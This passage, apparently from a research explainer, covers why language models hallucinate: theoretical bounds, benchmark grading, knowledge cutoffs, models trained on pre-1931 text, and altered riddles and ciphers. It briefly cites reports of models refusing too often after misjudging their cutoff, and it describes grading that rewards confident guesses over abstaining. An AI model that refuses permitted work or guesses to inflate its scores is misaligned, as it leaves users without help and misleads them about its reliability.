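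The theorem is

$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The proof covers two ways a model can fail the test. First, it may classify an error as valid. Its probability of generating that error is then more than 1/|E|, while the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears there. Second, the model may reject valid statements by giving them very low probabilities. If δ is small, the model generates low-probability statements about as often as they occur in true text. But there are only |V| valid statements, and each of those rejected has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they can contribute at most |V|/|E| to this output, and the rest must be errors.

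For example, suppose true text states the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often. The model knows 800 of them and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for the other 200. There are 364,000 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364,000. Each known birthday has a probability of 1/1,000, well above the threshold. Each date for an unknown person has a probability of 1/365,000, just below it. The model therefore wrongly rejects 200 of the 1,000 true birthdays and correctly rejects every error. It fails on 20% of the valid half of the test, or 10% of the whole test, and δ is zero:

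$$\text{err} \geq 2 \times 0.1 - \frac{1{,}000}{364{,}000} - 0 \approx 0.197$$

The actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 0.199, so the bound is very close.

If the model said "I don't know" instead of guessing those 200 birthdays, δ would rise to 0.2 and the bound would fall to about zero. But a large δ does not guarantee honesty. A model that answered "1 January" whenever it didn't know a birthday would have almost the same δ and would be wrong nearly as often as the model that guessed evenly.

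Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave too little total probability to the statements below the threshold, scaling all their probabilities up by the same factor would lower its cross-entropy, so training pushes the model toward that change. GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after post-training. Kalai and Vempala think this fits their theory, though their theorem uses a different kind of calibration.

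### A test with films and invented biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether models hallucinate more when a larger share of their training facts appears only once. They trained simple models on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. By varying how often the statements repeated, they raised the share that appeared exactly once from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, the proportion of the models' generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

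The direction fits the theory, but rarity was probably not the only cause. These models generated each item from only the one before it, so they could easily attach one film's director to another film's year. Miao and Kearns used the theorem as a guide and did not check the exact bound.

They also trained four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies and again found less hallucination when fewer facts appeared only once. They then tried to reduce hallucination by making the models less well calibrated. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. Late repetition increased hallucination in two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, but repetition at the start of training reduced hallucination in those models by 8% to 10%.

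Miao and Kearns think repetition works by making a model overconfident about a few facts, so it generates them more often and uncertain ones less often. This lowers the share of false statements without teaching the model any missing facts. They warn that the model may also generate the repeated facts too often.

### Errors that rarity does not explain

Training text mentions the capitals of countries many times, and models rarely get them wrong, as the theory suggests. Most books and articles also appear in several places, such as catalogues and their authors' websites, yet invented references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. A court fined lawyers $5,000 after they submitted cases that a chatbot had made up. Kalai and Vempala say their theorem gives no reason to expect such errors. One possible cause is limited capacity, since a network stores many kinds of information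 in its parameters and so records titles less reliably than a database does.

Other errors come from how a model represents text. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The model processes tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" instead of individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

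A model can also give a wrong answer when it has the facts it needs. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both, then a fact that ruled one out. To illustrate the problem, they describe a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity, and ask whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model may answer "Einstein" because his name so often appears with relativity.

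Without web search, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning switched off. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. They also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its low reasoning setting, had answered both questions correctly in 61% of the cases where it then chose the wrong scientist, so missing knowledge can't explain most of its errors.

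Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to frequent associations in the training text, but they could not measure those frequencies. A simple preference for famous names does not explain the results, because every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Their explanation would need more specific associations, such as between a person and a prize or university, which the study did not test directly.

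### Grading that rewards guesses

The theorem applies to calibrated models, so post-training could in principle remove the errors it predicts. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid hallucinating entirely if it answered only what it could look up in a database or work out with a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that post-trained models still guess partly because of how developers grade them.

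Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues took from popular leaderboards gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

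Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column, calculated from the others, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

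By accuracy alone, o4-mini is better, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the grading rule to each question. A right answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a stated confidence threshold. With t at 75%, for example, a wrong answer costs three points. If a model's chance of being right is q, answering is better than abstaining when

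$$q - (1 - q)\frac{t}{1 - t} > 0$$

which simplifies to q > t. The model should therefore answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. With t at zero there is no penalty, and it should always guess.

To see how such grading would affect a method for reducing hallucination, they had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy in every model. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for example, fell from 71% to 61%. When the question stated that a wrong answer would lose one point, the same method raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55 and also raised the other three models' scores.

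The experiment shows that a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a useful safeguard, but not how much of the hallucination in released models comes from the incentive to maximize accuracy. Developers do not always follow that incentive. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on most SimpleQA questions and was less accurate than o4-mini.

Telling a model about the penalty was not enough to make it abstain when it should. With penalties of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. They abstained more often as the penalty rose, but were still badly overconfident. Better grading could help developers train models to judge their own reliability, though the experiment did not test that.

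*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that grading rewards guesses but says this only adds to a baseline rate of hallucination caused by fundamental limits and flawed data. Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can abstain. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since a model will make some errors if it must answer every question but can avoid errors by leaving more questions unanswered.

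Li, Yi and Chen (2025) raise a different objection. They argue that tests and regulations focus too narrowly on whether statements are verifiable, and so miss fluent, persuasive text that distorts a subject without containing an error a grader would catch. Penalizing wrong answers would not solve this problem. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that classifying answers as right, wrong or abstaining leaves out a lot, including hedged answers and differences in how serious errors are. They also note that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

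At least one influential leaderboard has moved in the direction they recommend. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the testing company Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test graded only on accuracy, from its main index. One of the replacements, AA-Omniscience, tests whether models can answer technical questions correctly without hallucinating.

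### Error rates in 2026

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, models answer difficult factual questions without web search. Right answers raise the net score, wrong ones lower it and abstentions don't count, so a model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores zero. As of December 2026, the best model is Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% of its answers right and a net score of 67. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero. The current version is harder, because the company has removed questions that had become too easy.

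The scores imply that Claude Fable 5.2 gives wrong answers to about 12% of the questions and leaves about 9% unanswered or partly answered. But Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct:

$$\frac{12}{12 + 9} \approx 57\%$$

The same results could therefore appear in a headline as either 12% or 57%. The lowest hallucination rate on this measure is 4%, for versions of Gemini 4, followed by 8% for a small model, LFM3-1.7B. A low rate means that a model usually abstains when it can't give the right answer, so even a model that knows little can have one.

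Models differ greatly in how well they abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented names of microbes and told them to answer "NA" if they did not know a species. The models still assigned between 0.5% (GPT-5-nano) and 92% (Llama 3.2 3B) of the invented species to a group. GPT-5-nano is the smallest model in its family, so abstaining well does not require a very large model. But a model that always answered "NA" would get a perfect score on this test, whatever it knew about real microbes.

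Web search can supply facts that a model did not learn in training, and it helps most when good sources are easy to find. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5-thinking with search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. That leaves little room for improvement, because about 3% of the benchmark's answers are thought to be wrong.

Fan and colleagues built a harder test with 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with follow-up questions. Outside programming, models had to cite a source for every factual claim. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support it. Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate averaged about 60% without search and about 30% with it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives a rate of 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with search.

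A true claim with the wrong citation also counted toward these rates, so a rate of 30% does not mean that 30% of what the models wrote was false. Fan and colleagues also chose subjects that depend on obscure details. For example, half of the research questions were about papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Models with search still often cited real sources for claims those sources did not contain. In one example, a model correctly identified the SimpleQA paper but wrote that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. To find this error, a reader would have to open the paper, not just check that it exists.

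Search also cannot find a birthday that nobody has published. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds no clear answer, a benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards the model for guessing.

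## When the world changes after the text was written

Text that was accurate when written can also mislead a model if the world has changed since. Suppose the museum from the earlier examples opened on Mondays until the end of 2022 and has closed on Mondays since. Its Monday hours appear on 500 web pages, all correct when written, with 400 from before the change and 100 from after it. A model that fits this text gives "open" a probability of 80% when nothing in the context suggests a date.

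A reader who knew the dates would ignore the 400 older pages. People would have written them the same way whether or not the museum was going to change its hours in 2023, so they are not evidence either way (their likelihood ratio is one), and the 100 newer pages settle the question. But web pages often have no clear date, so a model has to infer it from the wording. If the museum changes its hours again after the training text ends, the model has no newer pages to learn from.

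A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training text ends, and developers usually state it. *Re-Search* (2026) lists August 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and January 2025 for Google's Gemma-4-31B. A model is rarely equally well informed about everything up to its cutoff, though these dates give that impression.

### Why the effective date differs from the stated one

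Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, define a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that best matches what the model learned. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well various models predicted each version. RedPajama's training text included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the versions it predicted best were from mid-2019.

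The researchers traced this to the training text, where over 80% of the Wikipedia articles were versions from before 2023. Web snapshots contain many old copies of articles, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly. By contrast, models trained on The Pile best matched Wikipedia from March 2020, because The Pile's developers had deliberately included a copy from that month three times. Models trained on a version of The Pile without the duplicates best matched an earlier date. The effective cutoff therefore depends on which version appears most often, not just on which is newest.

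News publishers mostly add new articles instead of rewriting old ones. Models trained on The Pile get worse at predicting New York Times articles from early 2020, when the models' web text ended. A model can therefore be up to date on news but years behind on subjects where people revise the same pages.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, such as when an actor died. They chose events that nobody could have predicted reliably, then used an algorithm to find sudden drops in answer quality.

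| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Cutoff stated by model | Drops in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | – | February 2023, December 2024 |

On a scale from 0 to 2, Claude Sonnet 4's answers averaged 1.25 for events before the first drop, 0.93 between the two drops and 0.05 after the second. Post-training may cause part of each drop, because developers train models to decline questions about recent events and the test gives no credit for declining. After its last drop, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions, while GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% and guessed much more often.

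*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and denied any knowledge of later events, but warns that a model's actual knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff. The only firm limit is the model's release date.

### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can't easily work out what a current model's training text left out. They can run a cleaner experiment by training a new model only on text from before a chosen year. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues did this in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on about 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's library.

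To keep out later text, the researchers checked publication dates and wrote rules to delete library stamps, donors' names and later editors' notes from scanned books. They also built the model's list of tokens from the old text alone. Ordinary instruction tuning would have brought in modern knowledge, so they accepted a sample response only if all its words, apart from function words such as "the", came from a single old passage. However, a modern model wrote some of the instructions paired with these responses.

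To test the cutoff, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025. They measured how poorly the base model predicted each event's description and year, in bits per byte (a byte is roughly one letter). The average was 1.24 for events up to the cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. Over a 100-letter description, the difference is about 37 bits, which makes the text more than 100 billion times less probable under the model.

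To check whether descriptions of recent events are simply harder to predict, the researchers ran the same test on a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its surprisal stayed roughly level from decade to decade and fell slightly for recent ones. The rise in TypewriterLM's surprisal therefore comes from its training text. But that rise reflects unfamiliar words, such as "Internet", as well as unfamiliar events.

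A second test asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events and give the year. The best version of TypewriterLM gave fully correct answers for 6.2% of the events before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it (about one in 1,168). The low score after the cutoff is weaker evidence of a clean cutoff than it seems, because the model could recall so little even from its training text.

Luo and colleagues traced some of the leaks to their sources. TypewriterLM correctly stated that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably because of a series of reports on American mineral resources. The filter had dated every volume to 1882, the year the series began. An earlier version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently from a journal of the US House of Representatives that began in 1789.

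Talkie-1930, described by Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) in *Introducing talkie*, is larger, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931, but it had a similar problem. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, an earlier, smaller version named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three of his New Deal laws, some with the wrong year. Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so the model could have guessed his name, but not the laws.

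The larger Talkie contains some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet it gave no fully correct answers about events after its cutoff in the test by Luo and colleagues. A score of zero on such a test therefore cannot rule out that a model's training text included material from after the cutoff.

The third example is in Classical Chinese, where the open collections give no publication dates. For *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) first dated many books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. Liu then redated the books with a language model and a set of rules, and trained a new model on 12,262 of them.

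Liu tested this model on histories compiled after 1840 and divided its surprise by a modern model's surprise at the same passages. The ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820, while for other modern models the ratio hardly changed. But the ratio rose gradually from a low point in the 1770s and was already unusually high for the 1830s, before the intended cutoff. The court records that supply most of the model's text on that period stop in 1820, and officials did not compile the next reign's records until 1856.

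People go on writing about an election or a court case for years, so a model whose training text ends a month after the event has only the first reports. The training text contains less about events shortly before the cutoff, which is another reason a model's effective cutoff can be earlier than its stated one.

### Later events and discoveries

Talkie's answers about the future resemble predictions from its own period or earlier. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our world looks like in 2026*, its answers described a Europe of a billion people, crossed by iron railways, and a ten-day steamship journey from London to New York. They also described a second world war as unlikely.

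Talkie's answer about steamships was out of date even for 1930, when the fastest liners already crossed the Atlantic in about five days. A model of text from before 1931 is mostly a model of much older text, for the same reason that RedPajama matched Wikipedia from 2019. Talkie's answers are therefore not a reliable guide to what a well-informed person expected in 1930. Its developers also used Claude models in its post-training, which they say inevitably influenced its behaviour.

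When a word is newer than the training text, a model may interpret the word without identifying what it refers to. Liu's model completed a sentence about the "fire-wheel carriage", a nineteenth-century term for a train, with text that attributed the name to the force of fire. This is a sensible reading of the characters, but it doesn't identify the machine. The earlier model, trained on books with unreliable dates, had correctly added that this was now called a train.

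Models like these could in principle show whether a system that learns from text can discover things the writers of that text didn't know. Levine and colleagues repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They also suggest testing whether models can come up with later inventions such as the helicopter and the photocopier. They do not report that Talkie has done any of this.

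Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on old text could write Python, a programming language that appeared decades after 1930. They showed the models a few example programs, then gave them new problems and 100 attempts at each. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, Talkie was given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. It wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The researchers think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, though copying the example with one change would give the same answer.

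The models did much worse than modern ones on these problems but improved slowly with size. Their failures are hard to interpret because old text differs from modern text in more than its date. In one experiment, models trained on machine-read scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, though simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin of Talkie on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on average, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff.

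A success would also be hard to interpret, because a model that contains details about the United Nations might have been trained on text describing the discovery it seemed to make. Researchers would have to search its training text before giving it credit.

### Telling a modern model to pretend

Telling a modern model to answer as if its knowledge ended in an earlier year would be much cheaper. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on three models in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* The instruction worked for about 82.5% of questions directly about a later fact, such as who was president, and for about 70% of words whose meaning had changed.

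Telling a model that its knowledge ended at an earlier date worked for only 19.2% of questions where a later event mattered indirectly. For example, a model told that its knowledge ended in 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020. The models often answered 2021, because organisers postponed the games during the COVID-19 pandemic. To answer 2020, a modern model has to link the 2021 date to the pandemic and exclude it because the pandemic began after 2018. A model whose text ended in 2018 would have learned only the original date.

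Models that reason before answering did better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of them, compared with 13% to 15% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. But reasoning can also bring up facts the model should ignore. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a filtered set of the same questions and found that telling GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its accuracy from 50.5% to 25.1%. Asking it first to restate its cutoff and recall a relevant fact from before that date raised its accuracy to 66.4%.

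Asai and colleagues also asked whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with the pretended cutoff set at or before the year of the event. Their best prompt got Llama 3.3 70B to answer "no" 89.5% of the time, up from 72.0%. Because "no" was always the correct answer, a model that gave it to every question would have scored 100%. The test measures how well a model withholds what it knows, but not whether it would answer other questions as an earlier model would.

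Giving a modern model an earlier date can even lead it to use knowledge from after that date. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave models economic data from particular months and asked them to predict how markets would move. Adding the date made all six of the 2026 models more pessimistic about months such as October 2008, compared with calm periods. When Jia attached a false date to the data, the models' pessimism tended to depend on the date rather than the data. The date prompted the models to use what people later wrote about the period, which a model trained only on earlier text could not have learned.

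The instruction also does little to change the model's expectations about wording. A model trained on older text has different expectations, as well as fewer facts. Luo and colleagues used a test in which models choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and rewrote some of the questions in older prose. For example, "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The modern model Qwen3-4B fell from 66% to 54%, while TypewriterLM rose from 36% to 40%.

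### The present date and newer documents

Current models also have trouble with the real date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 reports by the programmer Simon Willison and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of models that refused too often because they had misjudged their cutoff.

Rejecting a recent date makes some sense for a model of text. Training text that ends in 2025 contains no news from 2026, only things like novels set in that year and forecasts about it, so an article dated 2026 resembles fiction more than news. But nearly every conversation takes place after the model's training cutoff, so rejecting recent dates is wrong for almost every user.

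Van Adrichem and colleagues compared two ways of finding which year a model treats as the present. One uses verb tense. After "In 1960 there", a model should predict "was", and for future years it should predict "is" or "will". For 13 base models, the year in which predictions shifted from "was" to "is" or "will" was on average within about ten months of the cutoff. It was too early for eight models and too late for only one.

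The second way is to ask the model for the current year. The answers from the base version of OLMo2-1B, a small open model, varied widely with the wording and averaged 2011, although its training text ran to 2023. After instruction tuning, it always answered 2023. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the instruction data, the tuned model answered 2223. A model's statement about the date can therefore come from the small set of sample responses used to tune it, which may help explain why GPT-OSS-120B gave a training cutoff nearly three years too early.

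A model can repeat the year in its prompt and still write as if it were an earlier year. The researchers trained a version of OLMo2-1B with instructions that included a new year, then tested it on 351 different years. It stated the right year for 94.6% of them, but its verb tenses matched the new year for only 1.7%. Among the other models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B did best. It always stated the right year but used matching tenses for only 53.3% of the years.

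This is a simple case of conflict between stored knowledge and newer information in the prompt, and it suggests that getting a model to repeat an update is not enough. When Slocum and colleagues put false facts in models' instructions, the models often dropped them under challenge. That is the right response to a false claim, but it would be a mistake for a true report of something that happened after the training cutoff. A model can't always use its stored knowledge to tell the two apart, because both contradict it.

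Web search can supply the newer document, but only if the model looks for it. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. Its answer relied on older, less protective American standards, with no sign that they might be out of date. The European Union had set its limit at 15 in February 2024, after the model's stated cutoff of December 2023.

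That question doesn't include the word "latest" or a year, so even a model with search might not detect that the answer could have changed. Pęzik and colleagues also warn that a search may return incomplete results. They did not measure how often either problem occurs. In Fan and colleagues' tests, which were not limited to recent events, search roughly halved one model's hallucination rate but left many errors.

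Search engines also face the problem from the start of the museum example. If 400 pages give the old hours and 100 give the new ones, a search may return mostly old pages. The model then has to work out how old each page is and give one recent notice more weight than many pages that were once correct.

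## When a task departs from familiar text

A model can also answer incorrectly when the world has not changed, if a prompt is worded much like a well-known text but describes a different case.

An old riddle asks how a cowboy can arrive in a town on Friday, stay three days, and leave on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday". The riddle now has no trick, since three days after Friday is Monday, but language models often still answer riddles altered like this as if they had one.

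A model that fits text perfectly could make this mistake. Here is how, with made-up numbers:

1. For every writer who posts the version without a trick, 1,000 writers post the original.
2. One in 200 of those 1,000 writers types "Monday" by mistake. That makes five accidental Mondays and one deliberate one.
3. All six riddles have the same wording, but the answer about the horse follows five of them.
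4. A perfect model of this text therefore gives the answer about the horse a probability of 5/6, or about 83%.

In that case, the best prediction of the text is the wrong answer to the question. Someone who types the riddle into a chatbot probably wants it answered as written, so a good assistant should not treat "Monday" as a likely typo.

### Predicting mistakes from the training objective

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tried to work out in advance which mistakes next-word prediction would cause. They point out that Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds each year, do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried seeds. Similarly, a system trained to predict internet text should show signs of that training when people use it for something else.

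They predicted that models would do better on tasks that are common in text than on equally complex rare ones. They also predicted that models would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer. The second prediction comes from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

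The rot-13 cipher, which people use online to hide spoilers, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. "Owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". If a model represented the cipher perfectly, P(input | output) for "bjy" would be zero for every word except "owl", so it wouldn't matter how common "owl" is. But a network only approximates the cipher. Suppose it gives "bjy" a probability of 0.9 if the word is "owl" and 0.1 if the word is "own", and "own" is 100 times as likely as "owl" after "a bridge of their". The odds in favour of "own" are then (0.1 × 100) / (0.9 × 1), or about 11 to 1, so a small uncertainty about the cipher is enough to make the more common phrase the likelier answer, even though it is wrong.

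To test this, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, then shuffled the words to get sentences like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the original sentences from rot-13 but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

The commonness of the task mattered even more. The tests below compare similar tasks that differ greatly in how often they appear in text:

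| Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode letters shifted by one place | 82% | Decode letters shifted by two places | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse | 32% |

The common calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Sorting numbers is a useful control for the sorting test, because people mention ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% on the two orders, so sorting backwards is not hard in itself.

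GPT-4 was also better at encoding likely sentences in rot-13 than unlikely ones (21% compared with 11%). McCoy and colleagues suspect that it had partly memorised the coded forms of particular words. If so, it relied on having seen those forms, as it would for a birthday, even though they follow from a rule. They claim only that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models cannot do the harder ones. Asking for step-by-step work often raised the decoding scores, but the same pattern remained.

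### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 tasks while keeping the general procedure. One task was adding two-digit numbers in a base other than ten. In base 9, a column carries when it reaches nine, so 35 + 26 is 62 instead of 61. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy.

| Base | Direct answer | Step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples |
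|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

When given no examples, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to ten. It correctly named the next number in base 9 in 90% of cases, so misunderstanding the instruction was not the main problem. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 9 may be slightly harder than base 10 because its sums have more digits on average, but that could hardly explain a fall from 100% in base 10 to 23.4% in base 9.

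Their chess test is less open to this objection. GPT-4 had to judge whether a four-move opening was legal, and half of the openings were. Working step by step, it was right 87.8% of the time under normal rules. When the researchers swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops, its accuracy fell to 53.6%, barely better than guessing. It still always answered correctly when asked where those pieces now started.

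Wu and colleagues think general methods and memorised habits both contribute to the models' performance. Most scores on the altered tasks were above chance, and models that did well on the standard versions also tended to do well on the altered ones.

### What reasoning models changed

A year later, the same group repeated some of the cipher and word tests on a preview of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. The follow-up, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that one kind of gap had nearly closed and the other had not:

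| Test | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Acronyms from first letters | 76% | 100% |
| Acronyms from second letters | 3% | 99.9% |
| Decoding rot-13, likely sentences | 51% | 92% |
| Decoding rot-13, unlikely sentences | 13% | 47% |

The gap between common and rare tasks partly returned when the tests got harder. For example, o1 sorted ordinary lists of words about equally well in alphabetical and reverse order, but when every word began with "i" it did much better at alphabetical order. It also got nearly all acronyms right, whether they were ordinary ones or made from second letters, but used far more tokens to reason about the second-letter ones, so tasks can differ in difficulty even when accuracy is equal.

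On the cipher, o1 scores much higher than GPT-4 on both kinds of sentence, but the gap between its two scores is no smaller than GPT-4's. A short Python program would decode both kinds equally well. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the gap remains because a model's reasoning is also text that it generates, so its bias towards likely words can affect each step. A model that compares several lines of reasoning may also favour the one that ends in a more plausible sentence.

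### Altered puzzles in 2025 and 2026

Altered versions of famous puzzles are a harsher test than rare ciphers, because the model has often seen the original answer, which is now wrong. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. The best of the 11 models they tested were nearly perfect on the originals, but models did much worse than people on the altered versions and often repeated the stock solution. Prompts that gave the reasoning more structure helped but did not close the gap.

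In a 2026 study, Fascendini and colleagues took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one original, three girls share an umbrella and stay dry, because it isn't raining. In the altered version it is raining, but they have three umbrellas. The nine models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly answered 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of the wrong answers to altered riddles, the model treated the riddle as if it had a trick.

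The models looked for a trick in 82.7% of their responses to the original riddles but only 49.7% of their responses to the altered ones. Changing the words had a large effect, so the researchers go too far when they conclude that models do not evaluate a problem's content to decide whether it needs a trick. The models also differed widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro took most of the altered riddles literally, while each of the others looked for a trick more than a third of the time.

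All nine models answered without extended reasoning, so the study doesn't show how well they would do if they reasoned first. Earlier reasoning models had similar problems. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested models including o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and report that models that excelled at famous puzzles tended to fail trivial versions of them.

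The same kind of mistake occurs in questions that don't copy any particular text. In one example from Hu and colleagues, a car wash is 50 metres away and the user asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which is normal advice for 50 metres but leaves the car at home. The researchers tested four models on 500 everyday choices with a misleading cue like this. The error rate was 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.8% for GPT-5.2, 16.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36.4% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning.

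These rates don't show how often models give bad practical advice, because the researchers designed the questions to mislead. A few of the official answers are also debatable, such as the one on whether to speak to a theatre's lighting operator during a show or send a message.

More reasoning had uneven effects on the questions about scientists. It cut Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% and DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%, but GPT-5.2's fell only from 11.8% to 10.3%, and Gemini's rose slightly, from 2.5% to 3.2%.

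### A habit or a missing ability

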